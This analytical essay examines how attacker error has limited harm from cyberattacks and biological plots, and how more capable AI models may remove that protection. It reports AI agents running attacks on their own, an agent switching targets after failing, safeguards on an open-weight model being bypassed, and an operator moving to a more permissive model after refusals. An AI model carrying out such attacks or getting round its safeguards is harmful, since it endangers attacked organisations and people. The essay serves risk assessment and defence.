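Most attacks have no similar calculation or forecast. In 1994, for example, French commandos stormed a hijacked airliner after an informant revealed that the hijackers planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Woo writes that the chance of the informant failing was "at least 10%", but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Hindsight can also make a search look more powerful than it is. The path from the EgyptAir crash to September 2001 is easy to trace now, but an analyst in 1999 could have traced hundreds of others to disasters that never happened.

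Woo prefers group exercises because analysts differ in how well they can imagine plausible disasters. A group can catch one person's blind spot, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Before the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011, Japanese hazard models relied on an eminent seismologist's estimate that earthquakes in the region could not exceed magnitude 8.2. Outside review helps more. Starting with its analysis of the 1992 precursors, the NRC has let power companies check its work before publication.

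A better answer to the objection is to publish a range for the chance that a near miss would have caused harm, and to show how much the risk estimate depends on it. If ten near misses each had between a 5 and a 40 per cent chance of causing harm, they represent between 0.5 and 4 expected harmful attacks. That range is wide, but leaving the near misses out is also a judgement, because it treats their chance of causing harm as zero.

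Near misses can also lead an analyst to count the same risk twice. In the 20-attempt example, each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of doing harm when it began, which adds up to one expected harmful attack, and one attack did do harm. These are two measurements of the same risk, so an analyst who adds them gets two harmful attacks and a rate of 10 per cent, twice the correct figure.

To avoid this, the analyst should use near misses to improve the estimate of how often attempts do harm, rather than add them to the harmful attacks as extra losses. A subtler version of the problem arises when the probabilities come from the same records as the events. According to Sattison, the NRC's first study calculated both the frequency of disturbances and the failure rates of safety functions from the plants' operating experience over the same period. A dramatic failure could therefore appear as a precursor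 and also raise the failure rates used to score other precursors. An analyst can reduce this effect by estimating the rates from other data, or by leaving each event out of the data used to score it.

The attempts in a record may not be independent either. In 2024 the NRC counted one faulty diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant as two precursors because it affected both of the plant's reactors. Counting it twice makes sense for measuring the risk to each reactor, but only one generator failed. Similarly, seven failed ransomware attacks could all come from one faulty program. VECT 2.0's many affiliates, for example, all used ransomware with the same flaw.

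One correction could then remove all seven errors at once. In the example where errors come after the defences, the harm rate would rise from 5 to 40 per cent as soon as the developer fixed the program. A forecast that only halved the error rate would badly understate that risk. Defences can also fail together. Lloyd's reports that eight barriers failed in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, and that human error had made them less independent than they seemed. Multiplying eight small failure rates would have made the disaster look almost impossible.

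Attempts that share a tool, an attacker or an opening are not independent, so an analyst should group them and estimate what would happen if the shared factor changed. Grouping leaves fewer separate cases and widens the range of uncertainty, but counting copies of one attack as independent would make the range too narrow.

A large number of near misses might be good news, though. If defences keep stopping attackers, the record is evidence of resilience. In 2007, an earthquake shook Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant much harder than its designers had allowed for, but the plant stayed safe because they had built in generous margins. Lloyd's counts the event among the warnings before the Fukushima accident, but it was also evidence that the plant could withstand strong shaking.

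A near miss supports confidence only in the defences it tested. The earlier near miss gave no evidence about sea walls, and in 2011 a tsunami overtopped the protection at Fukushima, a different plant facing a different danger. In the 20-attempt example, 12 attacks were stopped. If the attackers' errors came before the attacks reached the defences, the defences stopped 92.3 per cent of the attacks that reached them. If the errors came later, they stopped only 60 per cent.

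Repeated luck can also look like resilience. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, insulating foam had come loose on more than 80 per cent of the missions for which NASA had pictures, and the loss was serious in almost 10 per cent. The shuttles had come home each time, but no defence had stopped the foam from hitting something vital. Lloyd's argues that NASA could have estimated the danger by multiplying the frequency of serious foam loss by the chance of critical damage when it happened. Seven attacks that fail through the attackers' own errors are similar. If they failed at a late stage, they show that attackers keep reaching the point where only a mistake stops them, but if they failed early, they show that attackers rarely get far enough to test the defences.

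## Whether better AI models remove attacker error in cyberattacks

The 20-attempt example assumed that better AI tools would halve the attackers' error rate. Whether they will depends partly on how many steps an attack takes. Most serious cyberattacks take many, and a mistake at any one of them can end the attack.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time (0.80¹⁰). If each step has a 95 per cent chance instead, the attack succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Cutting each step's failure rate from 20 to 5 per cent therefore makes the attack more than five times as likely to succeed.

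Longer attacks are even more sensitive. The last column below is for a 32-step attack, the same length as a simulated attack that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI models.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Retrying failed steps can help an attacker as much as greater accuracy. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step and can retry a failed step once with the same chance of success, a step fails only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The ten-step attack then succeeds about 66 per cent of the time, and allowing a third try at each step raises that to about 92 per cent.

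An attacker can retry a step only if they notice that it failed and the target gives them another chance. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and each try at a step has an 80 per cent chance of working. If three of the steps allow only one try, the attack succeeds at most about 51 per cent of the time, however often the attacker repeats the other seven. Failed tries may also attract attention. If the attacker can retry every step without limit, but each failure has a 10 per cent chance of leading someone to shut the attack down, the attack succeeds about 78 per cent of the time. If that chance is 50 per cent, the attack succeeds only about 31 per cent of the time, so retrying helps much less when someone is likely to notice the failures.

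The steps of a real attack aren't independent. Suppose each step of a ten-step attack succeeds 95 per cent of the time against half of all targets and 65 per cent of the time against the other half. The average success rate per step is 80 per cent, but an attacker who picks targets at random completes the attack about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if the steps were independent. Almost all of those successes are against the weaker half. An attacker who can recognise the weaker targets and attacks only those succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

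### A risk model with success or failure at each step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used arithmetic of this kind to estimate *uplift*, the increase in what an attacker can do with AI help, compared with the same attacker without it. Their report, from December 2025, covers nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind:

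expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. In their model a tactic either succeeds or fails, and an attack needs every tactic on its list to succeed. They asked for the chance of each tactic succeeding given that the previous one had worked, rather than assuming that the steps were independent. An attacker may use the same tactic several times, but the model has one probability for all the uses together, so that probability has to account for any expected retries.

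To connect these probabilities to AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change once a model could solve harder problems from two test sets, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates while playing various experts.

Estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine cases. It was higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every problem in both sets. The chance that an attempt succeeds also rose in seven cases, though not quite the same ones. No single factor explained most of the increase. In some cases AI mainly added attackers, and in others it mainly increased their success rate or the damage they caused.

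Estimated risk fell in two cases, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, much as Claude's false reports did in the 2025 espionage campaign. That would be accidental safety caused by AI. But part of the fall probably comes from the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, which lowered the averages.

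The simulated experts may also have underestimated the rise in risk in general. For ransomware attacks on small companies, where both groups gave estimates, the human experts expected a much larger rise, sometimes more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and list many limitations. They found little data on failed attacks, assumed that attackers could use a model's full abilities with no safeguards working, and did not account for how defenders might respond.

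A risk model that treats each step of an attack as a success or a failure can represent attacker errors that stop the attack, but not errors that only expose it. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets in but leaves identifying information behind. The model records a success because the attack continues, even though the mistake may get the attacker caught later. The crash that exposed the LiteLLM malware was a mistake of this kind.

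### What AI models could do in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025, AI models were not reliable enough to carry out a whole attack. Harme (2025), in *AI-driven cyberattacks remain rare as models show key flaws*, reported on more than 50 simulations by the security company Forescout. On the two tasks that involved finding software flaws, 48 and 55 per cent of the models failed. On the two that involved turning a flaw into a working attack, 66 and 93 per cent failed. No model completed every stage. Michele Campobasso, a researcher at Forescout, thought AI might make attacks more frequent but not necessarily more sophisticated.

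That result is now out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress with *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

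A 50 per cent success rate is of little use in a long attack, since ten such steps in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries. METR also reports time horizons at 80 per cent success, and their trend is very similar to the one at 50 per cent. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects similar trends at higher success rates, but measuring 99 per cent reliability would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The range between 95 and 99 per cent, where a long attack goes from unlikely to likely to succeed, is therefore hard to measure directly.

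AISI applies the 80 per cent standard to security tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks models could complete to this standard, measured by the time an expert needs, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which AISI thought would take an expert over eight hours.

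AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks for a model to attack. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If every step were equally hard, these results would imply that the models completed each step about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent of the time, respectively, including any retries. Improving per-step reliability by about two percentage points would therefore double the success rate. These figures are rough because each model made only ten attempts.

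The next improvement was larger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

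Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence interval. The conditions also favoured GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The last condition matters most for attacker error, because a failed attempt has almost no consequences on an unwatched network. The model may have made many mistakes and recovered from them all. Some of those mistakes could have ended an attack on a company that responds to suspicious activity.

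Some of the progress comes from letting models try more times and reason longer. In a Lyptus Research study of 291 security tasks, covered by The Decoder, a fivefold increase in computing budget raised the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker can therefore get somewhat more reliable results from the same model by using more computing.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate performance on messy work. However, much of Naam's data concerns research, where it is often unclear whether a task has succeeded, whereas it is clear whether a login has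 worked. The comparison may therefore not apply fully to cyberattacks.

### Agents that try again

Two cases from 2026 show how AI agents deal with failure in real attacks. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who ran an agent on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for servers running Langflow, the tool that JADEPUFFER's agent had broken into. It found one running a vulnerable version but couldn't get in because of how the owner had set it up.

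The agent then gave up on Langflow as a poor target. It compared ten families of software by how widely people used them, chose a more promising product and found three servers running vulnerable versions. Its attempts to attack them also failed, because the attack needed open access and the owners had required a login. The record ends after the agent checked more than 50 other servers without success.

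UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) says the operator gave one instruction "and walked away". Unit 42 wrote only that it couldn't recover any further instructions. On either account, the agent appears to have changed targets on its own.

The targets' own settings stopped these attacks, rather than attacker error. The login requirement was a defence, but the Langflow setting may have protected its target by chance if the owner didn't choose it for security. Unit 42 concluded that "the margin of failure was narrow" and that targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. In manual attacks, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

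The second case was a ransomware attack on schools in the UK. Baciu's analysis *3AM Hits European Schools*, which the security company Bitdefender published on 3 November 2026, describes an attacker who broke into one group of schools and then reached others. Some of the attacker's commands contained errors typical of a language model writing from memory, such as settings that didn't match the manufacturer's instructions.

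The attacker corrected the commands and retried nine times, at intervals of 40 to 101 seconds, whether changing a single detail or rewriting the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task, which suggested to Baciu that a person was choosing the steps and a model was handling the retries. At that pace, nine failures delayed the attacker by a total of 6 to 15 minutes.

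Baciu could not examine the attacker's computer and doesn't know which model was involved or whether a person was copying text back and forth. The timing is still fairly good evidence of automatic correction, since it is hard to think of another reason why large and small changes would take equally long.

The school attacker's errors gave little protection because the attacker could quickly retry with a better command. DeepSeek's agent met barriers that it could not overcome by correcting its own work, so it looked for a weaker target. That protects the original target but not necessarily anyone else. If an attack succeeds against 11 per cent of targets and the results are independent, an attacker who tries 20 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

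### The argument that capability removes accidental safety

The case for expecting more harm from better models has four premises:

1. Attacker error currently prevents a substantial amount of harm.
2. Better models make fewer of these errors or correct more of them.
3. Attackers will be able to use those models.
4. Many of the attempts that no longer fail through error will also get past the defences.

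There is little direct evidence for how much harm attacker error prevents. The Agent Incident Registry lists at most 18 failed attacks and has no field for attacker error, and in some of the best-documented failures, such as Google's zero-day and the Unit 42 campaign, defences were mainly responsible. The indirect evidence is better. If no model in Forescout's tests could complete an attack, a criminal who relied entirely on one of them would probably have failed. But most criminals in 2025 had other tools and skills, so that failure rate doesn't apply to attacks in general.

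The evidence that models make fewer errors, at least technical ones, is much stronger. AISI's and METR's tests both support this, and the school attack is an example from outside the laboratory. Even if Naam is right about the gap between tests and real work, a large gap only delays the improvement.

Access depends largely on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a shorter lag in general ability, about four months in May.

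GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can already build complete attacks without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple methods. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

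If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra's December result by about mid-2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden jumps of closed ones, and it found a larger gap between the two on its ranges than on its shorter tasks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked a skill needed for one step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If it lacked only the skill, a modest improvement could let a successor get much further at once.

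The premise about defences is the weakest. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and in the Unit 42 campaign ordinary settings stopped an agent that had made no obvious technical error. Many organisations have weaker settings than those targets, and some attackers will find those organisations, but nobody has measured how often a competent AI-run attack gets past an attentive security team.

### Less skilled attackers

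Better tools may also change who attacks. If they attract people who could not have attempted an attack before, the average attacker may be no more competent than today's, even though each person makes fewer mistakes than they would without the tools.

Low cost is one reason to expect more attempts. AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with a version of DeepSeek, and $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. UT Austin RSOC, a security centre for Texas universities and public bodies, argues that no college is too small to be worth attacking when an afternoon of an attacker's time costs nothing.

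Murray and colleagues estimated the largest increases in the number of attacks for amateur email fraud and for data theft by low-skilled criminals. They also expected more attackers to target small companies, but little change in the number targeting large ones. Overall, though, their models gave no indication that AI consistently helps beginners more than experts. The operator in Unit 42's case wasn't a beginner, since they wrote custom tools and their own attacks succeeded where the agent's failed.

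Harm could change even if the average error rate stayed the same. In the invented figures below, better tools help both groups, and beginners make six times as many attempts as before. "Fail" covers failures from any cause, including defences.

| | Attempts | Fail | Do harm | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | | | | |
| Experienced attackers | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Beginners | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
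| All | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| **After** | | | | |
| Experienced attackers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Beginners | 300 | 255 | 45 | 85% |
| All | 350 | 280 | 70 | 80% |

The share of attempts that fail is 80 per cent in both periods, but the number of harmful attacks rises from 20 to 70. Both groups improved, but the failure rate did not fall because so many beginners arrived. Someone who saw only that rate might wrongly conclude that AI had made no difference to attackers' competence. Without the improvement, the extra beginners would have raised the number of harmful attacks to 45, and the failure rate would have risen to about 87 per cent.

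The table counts every harmful attack equally. If beginners mostly hit small targets, the total damage could grow more slowly than the number of attacks. It could also grow faster, because the experienced attackers in the example do harm in 25 cases instead of 15 and are the most likely to choose large targets.

So the reply about less skilled attackers is correct about the average, but it doesn't mean there is less to worry about. To make a forecast, an analyst needs each group's number of attempts and failure rate.

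### Errors that produce no error message

Models correct mistakes best when they get feedback that they have made one. JADEPUFFER's agent got no such feedback when it discarded its key. Poor judgement and poor secrecy can also go unnoticed. An attacker may not learn for weeks that a target was worthless or that investigators have been reading their files.

Training favours tasks with results that a computer can check. METR found in its November update that models were weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has worked well in coding and mathematics because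 a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

Unit 42's case includes a clear secrecy mistake. On the operator's command, the agent shared files from the operator's main folder instead of a separate one. This exposed tools, target lists, passwords for AI services and records of the attacks to anyone who looked, which is how Unit 42 could describe the campaign in such detail. The operator had been careful elsewhere, emptying folders after use and turning off some logging. Unit 42 thinks an attack by hand would not have left the same evidence.

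Correcting mistakes quickly can itself leave a trace. The even timing of the retries was one of the main signs to Baciu that a model was involved. A defender could also have noticed the attacker's repeated work on the links between the schools' networks, because such links rarely change. A mistake that a model fixes in under two minutes may no longer stop the attack, but it still adds a failed attempt to the victim's records.

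These errors will probably last longer than faulty code, though there is no reason to think they are permanent. An operator can ask a second model to look for security lapses before an attack begins, and criminals can read published reports of how others got caught. These mistakes can also be discovered too late to help some victims. By the time Unit 42 found the files, the operator had already taken data from three organisations.

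### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of trusted organisations at first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing a vulnerability protects against both skilled and careless attackers, so it can make up for the protection lost when attackers make fewer mistakes.

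Finding a security flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster could therefore help attackers for a while if companies publish fixes faster than they deliver them.

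Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their estimates because they expected attackers to adopt AI before defenders did. That seems plausible for small organisations such as schools, which have few security staff, but less plausible for large software companies, some of which had early access to the best models. After AISI's December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess how well they could withstand an attack (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

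AI companies can also act as defenders by refusing requests and closing accounts. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests in the DeepSeek campaign and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected. The operator did not need that account to continue. Unit 42 thinks the restrictions probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek, the most permissive model available to them. This suggests that safeguards on closed models delay attackers for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, and not much longer.

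With the invented figures, defenders would have to stop 50 of the 70 harmful attacks that now get through, or about 71 per cent, to return to the 20 that got through before the better tools arrived. About 94 per cent of attempts would then fail, instead of 80 per cent.

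## Failed biological plots and what AI assistance changes

AI agents can now correct many of the technical mistakes that used to end a cyberattack. A biological attack also takes physical work, which an AI model can explain but cannot do. Few people have attempted one and nearly all failed, so there is little history for judging what AI help would change.

### The public record

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine people killed in terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Five of them died in the US anthrax attacks of 2001. The FBI concluded that a US government biological weapons researcher was solely responsible for those attacks.

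The richest group known to have attempted a biological attack was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult with tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists. Righetti cites estimates that it was worth between $500 million and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. South Africa's state biological programme cost an estimated $30 million and Iraq's an estimated $80 million, so Aum did not fail for lack of money.

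Aum tried several times to make biological agents, then gave up and turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, or 13 by other counts. A database that lists Aum only for this chemical attack omits its earlier biological failures.

By this account, Aum gave up on biological weapons because its attempts failed, not because anyone stopped it, so its biological programme is a case of accidental safety. The protection was only partial, because the cult moved to a weapon it could make.

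Later plots have mostly involved ricin, a plant poison. Police in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 arrested people over alleged ricin plots, and nobody used the poison in any of them. The arrests were a defence, but they also made it impossible to learn whether the plotters could have hurt anyone. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters at its height and taxed a large population, yet it produced only crude chemical weapons.

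Public counts leave out many attempts. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists believed that more than ten people a year set out to use it, over 30 times the public figure. State and local police don't have to report ideologically motivated plots they handle themselves. Most of the missing cases presumably did no harm, since deaths are hard to keep quiet. If so, both the number of people who try and the share who fail are higher than in the public record.

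### Why so few attempts succeed

The most common explanation for failed biological plots is that the work is difficult. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain from practice and mentors and can't easily write down. The anthrax attacks fit this explanation, because the man the FBI held responsible was a professional. Aum fits it less well, since the cult had scientists. They may have lacked the particular skills they needed, or the cult may have managed them badly, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

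Lack of motive is a strong rival explanation for why biological attacks are extremely rare. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet few attacks occur. Most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible, and an infectious disease could kill their own supporters. Those who do want many deaths have easier methods. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax attacks.

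Some plotters also give up early. Righetti combined case studies, surveys and data on other kinds of terrorism to estimate how long people persist. Of those who put in one month of work, about 32 per cent would continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. Many plots may therefore end before the plotters' laboratory skill matters.

Defences are the hardest explanation to measure. Righetti looked at very different crimes to estimate how often a capable person would get past the police and other practical obstacles. Of 32 plots to kill a US president since the Second World War, two injured their target, a success rate of about 6 per cent. Of 23 elaborate, high-value thefts, 18 succeeded, or 78 per cent. The true rate for a biological plot could be almost anywhere between these two rates.

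A good AI tutor would matter a great deal if lack of skill is the main barrier to biological attacks, and much less if hardly anyone wants to attack. But skill and motive are linked. Righetti points out that someone who expects a 1 per cent chance of success after a year of work is less likely to start than someone who expects a 20 per cent chance after three months. AI may also help with organisation. Former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram have described using it to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for biological weapons.

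The evidence best fits a mixture of limited motive and limited skill. Trained biologists are numerous and almost never attack, so motive is probably the main limit on them. Skill is likely to matter more among untrained people.

### Whether past attacks are a guide to the worst future one

Jeff Kaufman, who works on ways to detect engineered pandemics, argues that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst future one. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people, and the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five. But Kaufman thinks a small group may one day be able to threaten everyone, because attacks keep requiring less knowledge, talent and money.

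The more original part of the argument is about who would attack. Terrorists use violence for political ends, which a global plague would not serve. A few other people believe the world would be better off without humans. A small attack would cause suffering without achieving their goal, so they do nothing while a large one is out of reach and never appear in the record of small attacks.

Those who expect practical barriers to last can point out that senior US officials feared terrorist weapons of mass destruction after 2001, but militants managed only crude ones over the next two decades. Terrorists also tend to prefer technology that is already reliable. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single difficult step blocks every attempt, and that removing one would not make every attempt succeed. An attacker with Kaufman's motive would still need months of work, with many chances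 to fail, give up or attract attention.

Aum complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that a wealthy group with apocalyptic beliefs can exist, but it also attacked on a small scale and left a record of failure, and Kaufman's attackers would do neither.

The record of biological attacks is too small to rule out a catastrophe, which supports Kaufman on one narrow point. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. If there had been 24 similar attempts and none had caused mass deaths, the chance of mass deaths per attempt could still be as high as about 12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the record provides no evidence that the people Kaufman worries about are common.

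### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The organisers assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

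Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and could attempt each of five tasks as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed a core set that models the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but no biology teaching. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

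| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval or P value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

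The first row shows the main comparison, which Hong and colleagues specified in advance. AI made no statistically significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its planners had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

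The secondary results tend to favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks gives a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helped with a typical one.

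These results deserve less weight than the main one. Hong and colleagues designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the significant results for individual tasks all concern growing cells. The six-day difference in speed is significant among all participants (P = 0.02), but the difference in success rates is significant only when people who missed too many sessions are excluded. Results of that size could be due to chance, since there were several tasks and measures to compare. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. The results most likely reflect a modest benefit.

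AI assistance can help with individual steps without changing the final result, because participants had to succeed at all three core tasks. More than two-thirds of the AI group learned to grow cells, but only one in 19 completed all three tasks.

The participants did not always get much help from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

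Experts had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result. The median forecast was a 12 per cent success rate without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8 and 16 per cent.

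The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Nearly half left their estimates unchanged, which seems reasonable because the trial tested only novices and only one part of an attack.

### What the trial can say about newer models

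The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, partly because some of the failures were errors made by the earlier models.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from a DNA assembly task. Part of that task is pure planning, where a language model should be most useful. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

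Only 29 people therefore had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 56 had had workable plans, the same 12 successes would have been a rate of 21 per cent. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished. The true number would probably be lower, because people who plan well may also be better at lab work.

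Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. So part of the barrier that the trial measured was accidental safety, like that from an AI agent's faulty code, and it is disappearing in the same way. The hands-on work remained a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

Newer models still have gaps in practical judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge but did not apply it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on adapting published laboratory procedures.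 Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent, and the other eight scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent.

Both tests come from companies that work with laboratories, and both measure the judgement a working researcher needs. A novice who follows an established procedure needs less of it, so low scores are only mildly reassuring. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes similar evidence from professional use. In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, scientists used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

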